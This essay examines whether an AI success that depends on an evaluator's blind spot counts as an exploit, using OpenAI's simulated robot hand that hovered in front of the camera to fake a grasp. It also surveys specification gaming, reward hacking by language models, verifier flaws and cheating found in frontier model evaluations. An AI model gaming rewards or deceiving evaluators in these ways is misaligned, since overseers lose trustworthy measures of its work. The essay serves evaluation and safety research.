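# Evaluator blind spots as a test for AI exploits

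## The simulated robot hand and the terms needed to discuss it

In artificial intelligence, an exploit is a solution that gets a high score in a way that should not count as doing the task. Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them towards whatever scores well, and the score is a stand-in for what the developers want. Training therefore sometimes produces unexpected high-scoring solutions. Some are exploits and others are good answers that no person had thought of, and researchers have no settled way to tell them apart. One proposal is to ask whether the solution succeeded only because its judge could not see something. The standard example is a simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp an object because it hovered between the object and the camera.

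The judge in such cases is called the evaluator. It can be a person, a suite of software tests, a learned model that predicts human approval, or a language model that grades answers. The robot hand's evaluators were people watching short videos, and their role in training explains how the hand learned to hover.

### Learning from human comparisons

The hand came out of a collaboration between the AI company OpenAI and the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described it in OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (13 June 2017). The post announced a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Normally a programmer writes the formula for the reward, but for many tasks that formula is hard to write, and a slightly wrong one can produce behaviour that nobody wants.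 The researchers instead had a person watch two clips of behaviour and pick the better one, and the system worked out a reward from the choices. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such choices, which took the person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for backflips, and they judged the resulting backflip a lot less elegant.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in detail. Three processes run at the same time. In the first, a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, controls the robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm keeps adjusting that policy to earn more predicted reward. In the second, people watch pairs of clips of the robot's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and say which is better. DeepMind's announcement,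 *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), shows the four buttons they could choose from: left is better, right is better, it's a tie, and can't tell. The third process trains a reward model, a neural network that predicts how much reward each moment of behaviour deserves, on the choices people have made so far.

The fitting uses a short formula. Add up the rewards that the model predicts over the first clip and call the total R₁, then do the same for the second clip and call it R₂. The model's predicted probability that a person will prefer the first clip is

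exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 for the first clip gives about 88 per cent. Training changes the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discarded any pair that a person could not compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because raters still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better. This allowance covers scattered mistakes but does not cover people who make the same mistake every time, because the fitting procedure cannot distinguish a consistent error from a preference.

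People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did, and the contractors who did most of the judging spent three to five seconds on an average pair. The reward model scored everything the agents did. Training of this kind therefore has two evaluators in sequence. People set the standard through their choices, and the reward model applies it at every step, so an error in people's choices reaches the policy through the reward model.

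### What the hand did and what the evaluators saw

The robot's task was to grasp items. According to OpenAI, it positioned its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI gives no step-by-step history of the training, but the method suggests how it went. Early on, the hand moves at random, and in some clips it happens to end up between the camera and the object. In a flat image, a hand slightly in front of a ball can cover the same area as a hand closed around it. An evaluator who compares that clip with one in which the hand waves about to the side picks the first as the better grasp. The reward model then predicts high reward for similar positions, the policy shifts towards them, and later clips contain more of them. Hovering is presumably also easier to learn than grasping, because it requires no contact or grip.

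OpenAI says policies like this one "trick the evaluators", but whether the hand deceived anyone in a stricter sense is a separate dispute.

OpenAI's remedy was to add thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for the evaluators to estimate depth. The evaluators' difficulty therefore concerned depth as well as occlusion, though people usually describe the case as one of occlusion. The hand covered the place where the fingers should have met the ball, and the image gave little indication of how far apart the two were. The white lines let an evaluator see that the hand is nearer to the camera than the ball is, but they do not uncover anything behind the hand. If occlusion had been the only problem, the obvious remedy would have been a second camera or a different angle, and OpenAI mentions neither.

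A blind spot is a difference between real success and failure that the evaluator does not notice, either because the information is missing from what the evaluator sees or because the evaluator overlooks it. The simulated hand may be an example of the second kind. OpenAI wrote that the added lines made depth easy to estimate, so a patient viewer might have been able to estimate it without them, with effort.

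The case is thin evidence. OpenAI says the lines addressed the problem but does not report whether the hand then learned a real grasp, how many people judged it, or how often they preferred the hovering clips. The animation that illustrates the failure also includes the lines, so readers of the post presumably have more help seeing the scene than the first evaluators did.

Later writers disagree about where the case first appeared. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind post, reproduces the animation and credits it to the paper by Christiano and colleagues. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) correctly credits the OpenAI post. The paper by Christiano and colleagues covers eight simulated robotics tasks, seven Atari games and three new behaviours: the backflip, a running robot that moves on one leg, and a racing game in which the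 agent keeps level with the other cars. None of them involves grasping, and neither the conference version nor DeepMind's announcement of 12 June mentions the hand. The paper's figures, such as the 700 comparisons used for each of its standard robotics results, therefore don't apply to the hand.

Christiano and colleagues had considered what a person watching a clip cannot see. They removed the standard robotics tasks' penalty on large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints, because a human supervisor cannot see torques directly. Their instructions asked contractors to judge only events they had witnessed in the clip, and warned them to expect many "can't tell" answers where a pendulum had swung off the side of the screen. The "can't tell" option helps an evaluator who knows that something is missing, but the people judging the hand saw what looked like a grasp, so they had little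 reason to choose it.

Leike and colleagues chose a different example of a system gaming its reward, from the video game Pong. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward model had to estimate rewards for situations nobody had judged, and it sometimes overestimated them. The agent ended up hitting the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. The reward model in Pong went wrong because it lacked human judgements, whereas the one for the robot hand had human judgements that were mistaken.

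Lang and colleagues use two terms that apply well to the hand. The state is what is actually happening in the scene, and the observation is the part of it that reaches the evaluator. They assume that the evaluator forms a belief about the state from the observation alone. Two different states can produce the same observation. A gripped ball and a ball behind a hovering hand look the same, or similar enough that a person deciding in a few seconds could confuse them. The white lines changed the observation but not the task. The same problem can arise with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which developers now train using human feedback, because some of a chatbot's work happens in the background, where the person giving the feedback does not see it.

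The 2017 paper uses "observation" differently, to mean what the agent receives from its environment. In the paper's set-up, the reward model works from the agent's inputs and actions, while people judge from video. If the hand was trained the same way, the reward model may well have had data that distinguished a grip from a hover, but it still scored the hover highly because its labels came from people who could not tell the two apart.

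### Specification gaming and the spectrum of unexpected solutions

The simulated hand is an example of specification gaming, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A student does the same by copying another's homework to get the right answers without learning anything. Krakovna introduced a collection of AI examples in 2018 in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, where she conceded that the category was "somewhat vague" and explained that she meant clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions. By 2020 the collection had around 60 examples. When the objective is a reward signal, specification gaming is usually called reward hacking, though some authors use the two terms interchangeably.

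Nobody wrote down a specification of grasping, and the hand's literal objective was the output of the reward model. Krakovna and colleagues still include the case under the definition because they use "task specification" broadly, to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward, and because they count human feedback among the things that can make a learned reward inaccurate.

They also point out that whether gaming is unwelcome depends on the purpose. A researcher who uses Atari games to compare learning algorithms wants to know which algorithm collects the most reward, so an agent that finds a loophole shows that its algorithm is strong. Somebody who wants a robot to stack blocks has no use for a loophole that earns reward without stacking them.

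This leads Krakovna and colleagues to place such solutions on a spectrum. At the desirable end is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. At the other end is a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over. In both cases, a capable learning algorithm found a way to score highly that people had not foreseen. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the difference to the specification, since an inventive agent will find a good new solution if the specification is correct and game it if it is faulty. However, they write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between" the solutions along the spectrum.

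Asking whether the specification was correct cannot easily fill that gap, because designers often discover that a specification was wrong by looking at a solution and rejecting it. This isn't a problem for the Lego block, since everybody knows what a stacked block looks like. But for a solution in the middle, whose merit is disputed, it leads back to the question of whether the solution is good.

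The blind-spot test is one proposed way to distinguish exploits from other successes. A success has blind-spot dependence if the evaluator that passed the behaviour would have failed it after noticing the difference it missed. On OpenAI's account, the simulated hand qualifies, because the hovering clips were favoured for looking like grasping, and an evaluator asked to reward a grasp would have been very unlikely to pass them if it had noticed the gap between the hand and the object.

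People disagree about what such a finding shows. Some hold that a success is an exploit if it depends on a blind spot, which makes the hand's hovering an exploit. Others hold that the test shows only that the evaluation was flawed, because it needed a better view of the scene, and doesn't settle whether the solution itself was legitimate. Still others think the real question is whether the system deceived the evaluator by creating or strengthening a false impression.

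## The case for calling successes that depend on a blind spot exploits

The blind-spot test is strongest when stated precisely, because a vague appeal to what a judge "could not see" would cover almost any mistake in evaluation. The set of states, S, contains everything that might really happen in an attempt, down to the position of each finger. The observation map, O, takes each state s to the observation O(s) that reaches the evaluator, such as a short clip from one camera. The pass rule, P, assigns each observation a pass or a fail. The set of genuine successes, G, contains the states in which the system has done the task.

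A state s is a blind-spot pass if it meets three conditions:

- The evaluator accepts it, so P(O(s)) = pass.
- It is no genuine success, so s lies outside G.
- The same evaluator would reject it after registering the difference that it missed between s and a genuine success.

Supporters of the test hold that every success that depends on an evaluator's blind spot is an exploit. No published author appears to have stated the test in exactly this form, although several have come close.

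The rejection condition needs the most care because it concerns a judgement that nobody has made yet. P is defined only for observations of the old kind. If the evaluator has been judging from a front view, P has to be extended to cover a front view together with a side view. If O⁺(s) is the fuller observation and P⁺ is the extended rule, the condition is P⁺(O⁺(s)) = fail. The extension is usually easy for a person, who can still judge whether a robot is holding a ball when given a second view. It is harder for a suite of software tests, since a suite with one more test is arguably a different evaluator. The sensible reading of "the same evaluator" is that the standard stays fixed and only the information changes, because a new verdict under a different standard would not be evidence of a blind spot.

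Dropping the rejection condition would leave a simpler and broader notion. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses it for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains language models on automated checks, such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running code against tests. The paper calls a response a "hack" if the verifier accepts it (R = 1) but it is incorrect (c = 0), whatever made the verifier accept it. This definition suits the paper's study of how often training produces such responses. But it groups verifiers that miss a failure with verifiers that register the failure and reward it anyway, and the blind-spot test treats these cases differently.

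### Three sources of wrong passes

An evaluator can pass a failure because of missing information, unused information or a wrong reward.

When information is missing, the failure s and some genuine success g produce the same observation, O(s) = O(g), so every pass rule based on O must treat them alike. More judges or more careful ones would not help, because an evaluator can reject s only by also rejecting g. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The sensor then reports the maximum whatever the true reward is, so its reading gives no information about how well the robot is doing.

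With unused information, the two observations differ but the evaluator gives them the same verdict. Perhaps the difference was small, or the evaluator was in a hurry or did not know what the difference meant. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the method that trained the simulated hand, lists these failings separately from missing information. It calls partial observability a tractable problem, since developers can give evaluators everything the policy observes, though perhaps not in a form that is easy to take in. It calls difficult tasks a fundamental problem, because human intelligence is limited. For example, a person can miss a bug in a long program even when every line is visible.

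With a wrong reward, the evaluator registers what happened and passes it because its rule rewards something other than the task. The best-known case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent trained on the game's score circled in a lagoon and kept hitting the same three targets. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, quotes the original report that the agent scored on average 20 per cent above human players without finishing the course. The scoring program counted the targets correctly. Adding the fact that the boat was circling to the program's input would not change the score, because the program has no rule against circling. The designers would object, but they are a different evaluator from the scoring program.

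The test covers missing and unused information but not wrong rewards. Nearly everybody who writes about reward hacking counts the boat, which had a wrong reward, as an example, so depending on a blind spot cannot be the definition of an exploit. Supporters of the test can reasonably claim only that a success that depends on a blind spot is an exploit, though there may be other kinds.

Other writers have drawn related lines. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, describe the quality of a piece of work as a list of dimensions, of which an evaluation covers only some. Each dimension has a weight w for its true importance, and each covered dimension also has a weight r for how much the evaluation rewards it. A number λ between 0 and 1 gives the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the true goal, drives the agent's behaviour. Their distortion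 index is

λ(r/w) + (1 − λ)

for a covered dimension and 1 − λ for an uncovered one. Suppose λ is 0.5. A quality outside the evaluation gets an index of 0.5, and one that the evaluation rewards at twice its true importance gets 1.5. If the same effort buys the same improvement in every dimension, an index below 1 means the agent puts in too little effort there and an index above 1 means too much. The uncovered dimensions correspond roughly to blind spots, and the over-rewarded ones to wrong rewards. Wang and Huang's own example of over-rewarding is the length of answers, which an evaluator can see perfectly well. A covered dimension can also suffer neglect if its weight is too low, so being visible to the evaluator does not protect a quality.

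*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a paper on detecting reward hacking in language models, makes a similar division between rewards that check only the final answer and reward models that have learned to favour features such as style or length. Everitt and colleagues instead group the shower and the boat together as "reward corruption". They study what an agent can learn from a reward signal that may be wrong, and for that purpose the cause of the error matters less than the size of the gap between observed and true reward.

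Accounts differ on whether the simulated hand is a case of missing information or unused information. Dharna and colleagues attribute the failure to people seeing the scene from a single perspective, which suggests that they never received the information they needed. The depth lines that OpenAI added suggest instead that people had the information but did not use it. The test gives the same result either way.

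The blind-spot test can give different results for different evaluators. If the reward model trained on people's choices had data that showed the gap between the hand and the object, its high score for hovering was a wrong reward. The hand's success therefore depended on a blind spot in the people, but perhaps not on one in the model. A claim that a success depends on a blind spot is incomplete until it names the evaluator.

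### An example with two cameras

In a hypothetical example, a robot makes 100 attempts to pick up a ball. It grasps the ball in 40 of them, hovers in front of the ball without touching it in 30, and obviously misses in 30. An evaluator watching through a front camera judges whether the robot is holding the ball, and passes the 40 grasps and the 30 hovering attempts, 70 in all. The same evaluator then judges the same attempts by the same criterion with a side camera added. The side view shows the gap between hand and ball, so only the 40 grasps pass.

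| What happened | Attempts | Front camera only | Front and side cameras | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 40 | pass | pass | genuine success |
| Hovering | 30 | pass | fail | blind-spot pass |
| Visible miss | 30 | fail | fail | ordinary failure |

The 30 hovering attempts meet all three conditions. The evaluator accepted them, none was a grasp, and the evaluator rejected them once the gap was visible. Neither the grasps nor the visible misses meet all three, because the grasps are genuine successes and the evaluator never accepted the visible misses.

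A change to the example shows why the test requires that a blind-spot pass not be a genuine success. Suppose that glare on the side camera hides the fingers in 5 of the 40 real grasps, so the evaluator rejects those too. With both cameras, 35 attempts now pass and 35 change from pass to fail. Only 30 of those that change are blind-spot passes, as before. The other 5 are real grasps that the glare made look like failures, and without the requirement the test would count them as exploits.

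Suppose instead that the side camera works, but the evaluator is instructed to reward the robot for getting its hand close to the ball. The evaluator sees the gap and passes the hovering attempts anyway. All 70 still pass and 30 are accepted errors, but none is a blind-spot pass. Better cameras won't fix this because the fault is in the instructions.

### The nearest published tests

The published work closest to this test is *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), in which Helff, Delfosse and colleagues gave language models puzzles about trains. In a simplified version, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, train1 has a blue car and is westbound, and the model has to find a rule that explains the difference. A good answer is that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. But a model can also just answer that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound. A verifier that checks only whether the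 answer labels each train correctly accepts both answers.

To tell a general rule from a list of individual trains, Helff and colleagues check each answer again after renaming the objects, so that train0 becomes t1, for example, while the colours and the relations between objects stay the same. A rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but a list that names train0 fails because no train has that name any more. The researchers call an answer a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. The procedure also catches answers that look like general rules, such as one model's rule that identified eastbound trains by the names of individual cars.

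Helff and colleagues' renaming check matches the rejection condition unusually well. The original and renamed checks both test whether the answer labels every eastbound train as eastbound and no westbound train as eastbound, so they apply the same standard to different cases. The verifier had the whole answer from the start, which makes this an example of unused information. Unlike the blind-spot test, their method has no separate set of genuine successes, and any answer that fails the renamed check counts as a shortcut. That is reasonable for these puzzles, because any rule that captures the pattern must survive renaming. The two conditions need to stay separate where the second check can itself go wrong, as with the glare on the side camera.

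Lang and colleagues supply much of the formalism, including the map from states to observations, but they measure how large the evaluator's error is. Their evaluator forms an expectation of how much reward a sequence of states has earned, and the overestimation error is the amount by which this expectation exceeds the true reward. If the expectation is 10 and the true reward is 4, for example, the error is 6. A pass rule doesn't record the size of the error, but it is closer to how test suites and many graders work.

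*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), uses the phrase "blind spot" more broadly. It describes an evaluator as compressing a complicated human goal into a simple score, so that different behaviours get the same score. Blind spots are the places where the score stays high while the true value drops, which would include the boat in the lagoon. The survey also lists "blind-spot exploitation" among the ways of exploiting a judge and "camera-angle hacks" among the ways of exploiting the environment. On the test given here, the camera angle gave the hand's evaluators their blind spot, so the two categories overlap in the standard example.

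### What speaks for the test

One attraction of the test is that people can apply it without knowing anything about the system's mind. In the case of the hand, they don't have to establish whether the policy represented the camera, knew about the evaluators or wanted anything. This is useful when researchers cannot inspect a system's internal workings, as with the commercial models that Helff and colleagues tested using only their outputs. The US standards agency NIST takes a similar approach to cheating in AI evaluations. When judging the validity of a measurement, it considers whether the behaviour went against the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood this.

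*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, uses a criterion based on purpose. Its auditors count an exploit attempt only when an agent carries out an exploiting action and its commands show the purpose, for example when it returns stored public answers by looking up the name of a part. They include attempts that were later blocked, and they record ambiguous specification gaming separately. Each criterion can therefore count cases that the other excludes. A blocked attempt to recover hidden answers is an exploit attempt in *OWE-Bench* but can't be a blind-spot pass, because nothing passed. The hovering hand is a blind-spot pass, but a robot arm's movements don't show purpose the way a command to read a hidden file does. Because the blind-spot test ignores purpose, it also catches honest mistakes that an evaluator happens to miss, which many people would hesitate to call exploits.

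The test also explains why the score was high. In the front view, a hovering hand looked like a grasping one, so people rewarded it. Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, which describes the hand correctly but doesn't explain why people rewarded hovering. Knowing the reason helps in choosing a repair. Evaluators who lack information need another camera, while those who have it but don't use it need more time, training or visual aids. If a bad solution's success doesn't depend on a blind spot, the rule itself probably needs changing.

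Another advantage is that surprise does not count against a solution. When AlphaGo played Move 37, players thought the operator might have made a mistake, according to David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team (his recollection is reproduced by Dharna and colleagues). The move was a shoulder hit, which players learn to make on the third or fourth line, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. But both players can see the whole board in Go, and the rules settle who has won, so there was no hidden fact about the stone that would have turned AlphaGo's win into a loss if someone had noticed it. The spectators did not at first understand what the move was for, and their opinion of it rose once they did, whereas learning more about the hovering hand makes the verdict worse.

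This shows only that Move 37 did not succeed because of a blind spot. The test does not cover cases where the reward itself is wrong, so showing that the move was not an exploit also requires that AlphaGo's developers wanted it to win, which nobody disputes.

Finally, people can check whether a success meets the conditions by supplying the missing information, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the verdict changes, as with the side camera. The result is only as good as the new information. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an audit of 2,821 cases in which a model's program had earned a reward from a weak set of tests and then failed a fuller set. The auditors found that some of these failures did not show that the program was wrong, because the fuller tests sometimes rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. As they revised their written rules for sorting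 the cases, the headline share fell from 68.84 to 47.57 per cent. A fuller view is usually better evidence about G than a partial one, but it doesn't define G.

### One attempt, a policy or a training process

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, recommends that reports of reward hacking state their unit of analysis, their rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether closing the loophole stops the behaviour. The unit of analysis matters for the blind-spot test because applying the test to an attempt, a policy or a training process can give different results.

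The test is clearest when applied to a single attempt, as in the definition above. Each of the 30 hovering attempts either meets the conditions or doesn't.

The natural measure for a policy is its rate of blind-spot passes. In the camera example, these are 30 of the 100 attempts, or about 43 per cent of the 70 passes. The test doesn't set a rate at which a policy becomes an exploit. If a robot grasps the ball 99 times and once drops it behind its own hand, it has one blind-spot pass, but it would be odd to call its policy an exploit. Lang and colleagues give a mathematical example of a policy that is the best available and still looks better than it is. Their notion of deceptive inflation has no such threshold and depends instead on whether a policy increases the overestimation relative to a reference policy.

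Whether a training process exploits a blind spot depends on whether training pushes the system towards that blind spot. Moya and colleagues show why the reward may not prevent this. In their set-up, the verifier accepts all correct responses and some incorrect ones, and training maximises the total probability of acceptance, so a hack gets the same reward as a correct response. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that the robot trains for another week on the front camera's verdicts and then makes 20 grasps, 75 hovering attempts and 5 visible misses. Its passes have risen from 70 to 95 while its grasps have fallen from 40 to 20, so training has rewarded a worse policy, which no single attempt could have shown.

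A finding at one level doesn't carry over to the others without further evidence. A policy that usually grasps could hover once by accident, and a policy that often hovers could have done so before any training on the evaluator's verdicts. Training experiments can separate these possibilities. In one, Helff and colleagues trained two identical models against different verifiers.

### Does the test borrow the designer's intent?

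The test depends on what the evaluator would have said after noticing the difference they missed, but evaluators miss countless differences. The people judging the hand could not see the back of the object, the temperature of the motors or the forces in the joints. Only some of these facts bear on whether an attempt succeeded, and we can't pick out the gap between hand and object as relevant without already knowing that the task was to grasp. If the designers had also cared about wear on the motors, a real grasp that overloaded a joint would have been a failure that the evaluators missed. Critics can therefore object that the test doesn't distinguish exploits from legitimate solutions at all, because it assumes a set of genuine successes, G, and choosing that set already mostly separates the two.

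Researchers who study imperfect rewards acknowledge the same dependence. Everitt and colleagues say that the true reward in the boat race might be the boat's final position or its finishing time, "depending on the designers' intentions". *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, calls the definition of the intended reward "already a choice". A correct answer reached through faulty steps is a success if the intended reward is for a correct final answer, but a false positive if it is for valid reasoning.

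Two mathematical results sharpen the objection by showing that G has to come from somewhere other than the evaluator's verdicts. Moya and colleagues compare a world in which every accepted response is correct with a world in which some are hacks. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, the complete record of training follows the same distribution in both, so no program that monitors the record can tell which world it is in. Everitt and colleagues prove something similar about an agent that learns from its own observed reward. If any relation between observed and true reward is possible, the robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower cannot know whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for something else, such as baking cakes.

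Supporters of the test can accept all of this and reply that the test still explains how the failure passed. From G alone, we can tell only that a hovering hand and a boat circling in a lagoon are both failures with high scores. We also need the rejection condition to tell that people rewarded the hand because they missed a gap, whereas the boat's scoring program worked exactly as its makers had written it. That difference determines what to repair.

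Another reply is that the designer's intent is often easy to borrow. Nobody has to write down a general definition of grasping before running the test, just as people could pick out the better backflip without a formula for one. It is enough to show the evaluator the side view and ask again. An evaluator who says "that isn't holding it" has supplied the relevant part of G, and would probably not have cared if shown the temperature of the motors. The person running the test still decides what to show, but can reduce the influence of that decision by showing more.

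The test works when evaluators agree once they have the facts. It doesn't work for a correct answer with faulty steps if, after reading the steps, one teacher fails it and another passes it. Their reactions show that they have different standards. The answer passed because of a blind spot by the first teacher's standard, but it is a success by the second's, and more information about the answer cannot settle which standard the task should have had. People would hardly dispute what counts as a grasp in the case of the hand, so the test can explain that failure without deciding anything controversial.

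## The case that the test faults only the evaluation

Critics can agree that the hovering hand passed because of a gap in the evaluator's view, and still deny that we learn anything about the hand from this. Suppose we record every movement of one hovering attempt from the example with two cameras, then replay it. The evaluator passes the attempt when it has only the front camera and fails it when it has both, although the joint angles, the position of the ball and the gap between hand and ball are the same in each replay. If the attempt is an exploit with one camera and an ordinary failure with two, the critics argue, the cameras must account for the difference, so the word "exploit" describes the cameras. Similarly, a man can become shorter than his son without changing, because his son has grown.

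The argument is also stronger because blind spots exist before any AI system finds them. In the model that Moya and colleagues use, the verifier and the standard of correctness together fix which wrong responses to a prompt will pass. Training doesn't change this set, only how often the policy produces the responses in it. People can therefore look for blind spots without studying how any AI system behaves. *Veritas* (2026) audits the official scoring programs of six benchmarks in this way. For one of them, Agents' Last Exam, the auditors ran candidate solutions against the evaluators of 82 tasks, and 27 evaluators either accepted a wrong candidate or rejected a correct one. One evaluator, for a data-processing task, compared five total counts but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". *Where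 the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes its own audit of reward checkers as "verifier-level, not model-level" and involves no training runs.

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, ranks verifiers by where their standard comes from. The lowest-ranked verifiers rely on the AI system to specify what needs checking. Higher-ranked ones use an independent source, such as known answers, which can show that a proposed answer is correct but not that the list of answers is complete. In one example, a maths problem had the answers 0 and 2, but the system proposed only 2. The verifier substituted 2 into the problem, found that it worked and passed the answer. It could not detect the missing 0 because it checked only what the system proposed. Solving for all the answers and comparing them with the system's would have exposed the omission.

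Yin traces every verification failure in four small studies to the source of the standard and none to the checking itself. The evidence is modest because this is a single-author preprint and the verifiers did not make the system more accurate. On 20 maths problems, the system with verification solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the plain language model solved all 20 each time. Some failures also arose because the AI system had split a problem into the wrong parts or had itself declared the condition to check. The designers were at fault for letting the system set the standard for its own work, but the system still made the mistake.

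### Positions close to this view

A NIST report of 28 November 2025, by Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman, comes close to the critics' view. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had searched the records of its own evaluations for cheating, which it defines as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators have implemented it, so that the measurement loses validity. This definition doesn't depend on the model's understanding, because people use a score to predict how a model will perform elsewhere, and a score that comes from a loophole is a poor predictor regardless. Such scores also make comparisons unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions loses to one that doesn't.

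In one of CAISI's cyber benchmarks, models had to attack a server through a particular known vulnerability. Some crashed it with a generic denial-of-service attack instead, and at least 4.8 per cent of the logs contained a success of this kind. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI then changed the task's rules. Causing the outcome without using the vulnerability now counts as a failure. CAISI also relaxed a rule against looking up any additional information, because it considered it reasonable for a model to download the target's source code. Downloading the code would have broken the old rules but complies with the new ones.

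This resembles the camera argument, but CAISI's criterion is the evaluator's intent, which had not changed. By that criterion, the download was never cheating, whichever rules were in force. Likewise, a hovering hand goes against the intent of an evaluator who wants a grasp, whether there is one camera or two. NIST also limits its claim to the validity of measurements, and calls a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions "a separate and important issue". NIST therefore agrees with the critics that evaluators can find that a measurement has failed without examining the model's understanding, but it does not claim that the finding concerns only the measurement.

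DeepMind's 2020 post is closer to the critics in its wording. Krakovna and colleagues write that misspecification of the task causes specification gaming, "rather than any flaw in the RL [reinforcement learning] algorithm". They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so improving the algorithm can make the result worse. One commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the post seemed to leave designers of learning algorithms with nothing to contribute. That is a little unfair, because the post also asks whether people could design agents that correct a designer's false assumptions instead of gaming them.

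The claim about causes doesn't settle what is wrong with the solution. In the case of the hand, the learning algorithm may have worked exactly as its designers intended, adjusting the policy towards whatever the reward model scored highly, but the resulting policy still could not pick anything up.

### What stays the same when the camera changes

A hovering hand fails to grasp the object no matter which evaluator judges it. Adding a side camera stops that failure from earning a reward but doesn't change the number of grasps. The critics are right that a change of evaluator can make "passes because of a blind spot" false of an unchanged attempt, while "fails to grasp" stays true.

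The camera argument also works in reverse. If the front camera stays the same and the behaviour changes from a grasp to a hover, the evaluator passes both attempts, but only the hover passes because of a blind spot. By the critics' reasoning, the behaviour must account for the difference, so "exploit" describes the behaviour. Because the argument supports both conclusions equally well, it cannot show that the test faults only the evaluation.

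Comparisons between AI systems support the same point. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey, cites a benchmark of reward hacking with tools. The language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases, and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. Both models faced the same evaluation, so it cannot explain the gap by itself. The survey treats the result as suggestive because it covers one family of models under one protocol. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), researchers built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the agents' capabilities, including model size and training time. More capable agents often got more of the faulty reward and less of the true one.

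In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports a different pattern in released models. Every model it tested attempted to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations, but more capable models did not attempt it more often. The institute attributes much of the variation to how developers trained each model. These results don't contradict the 2022 experiments, whose agents had trained directly on the faulty rewards. Both sets of results make it hard to attribute exploits to the evaluation alone.

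This is one reason why the reporting rules in *EvalSafetyGap* cover the system as well as the evaluation. They also cover the number of independent runs, whether the system could inspect the tests or scoring code, and whether closing the loophole stops the behaviour. The last of these matters most here. If a robot still hovers after its evaluator has started failing the hover, a buyer needs to know that, and a report on the camera alone would leave it out.

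### Exploits as relations

One can answer the critics and still accept that the camera matters. Camouflage is a relation between an animal and a viewer. A brown moth on bark may be invisible to a bird that hunts by sight but easy to find for a bat that hunts by sound, so the same moth can be camouflaged from one and not the other. Camouflage still depends on the moth as well as the viewer, because a white moth on the same bark would not fool the bird. On the relational reading, "exploit" works the same way. The hovering attempt exploits the evaluator with only the front camera but not the one with both cameras, so whether it is an exploit depends on both the attempt and the evaluator.

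Several published definitions already have this form. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates one that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022. Let J_R(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under reward function R. Two reward functions R and R′ are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π).

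In other words, the two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, let R reward each pass on the front camera and R′ reward each grasp. When the robot trained for another week on evaluations from the front camera, its passes rose while its grasps fell, so the later policy is better under R and worse under R′.

Whether R and R′ are hackable depends on the set of policies as well as on the cameras. Suppose another robot's arm is too short to reach the blind spot between the camera and the ball. If the front camera is otherwise reliable, R and R′ agree about all of this robot's policies and are not hackable relative to them, even though the blind spot still exists. *Checking the Checkers* applies a similar condition to training, and calls a systematic false pass "exploitable" only when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce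 it.

An online post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, describes a common usage in which reward hacking is a relation between a model, the reward that trained it and an assumed true reward. Adding a side camera after training changes none of these, so the hovering policy is still a case of reward hacking. Adding it before training would change the reward, but it would probably also change the policy, because hovering would no longer earn the reward. The camera argument needs the behaviour to stay the same while the camera changes, which is true of a replay but probably not of training.

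A drawback of the relational reading is that calling something an exploit, like saying it depends on a blind spot, is incomplete until somebody names the evaluator. People who want a single list of bad solutions will find that unhelpful, though they already accept that words like "camouflaged" and "legal" are incomplete in the same way.

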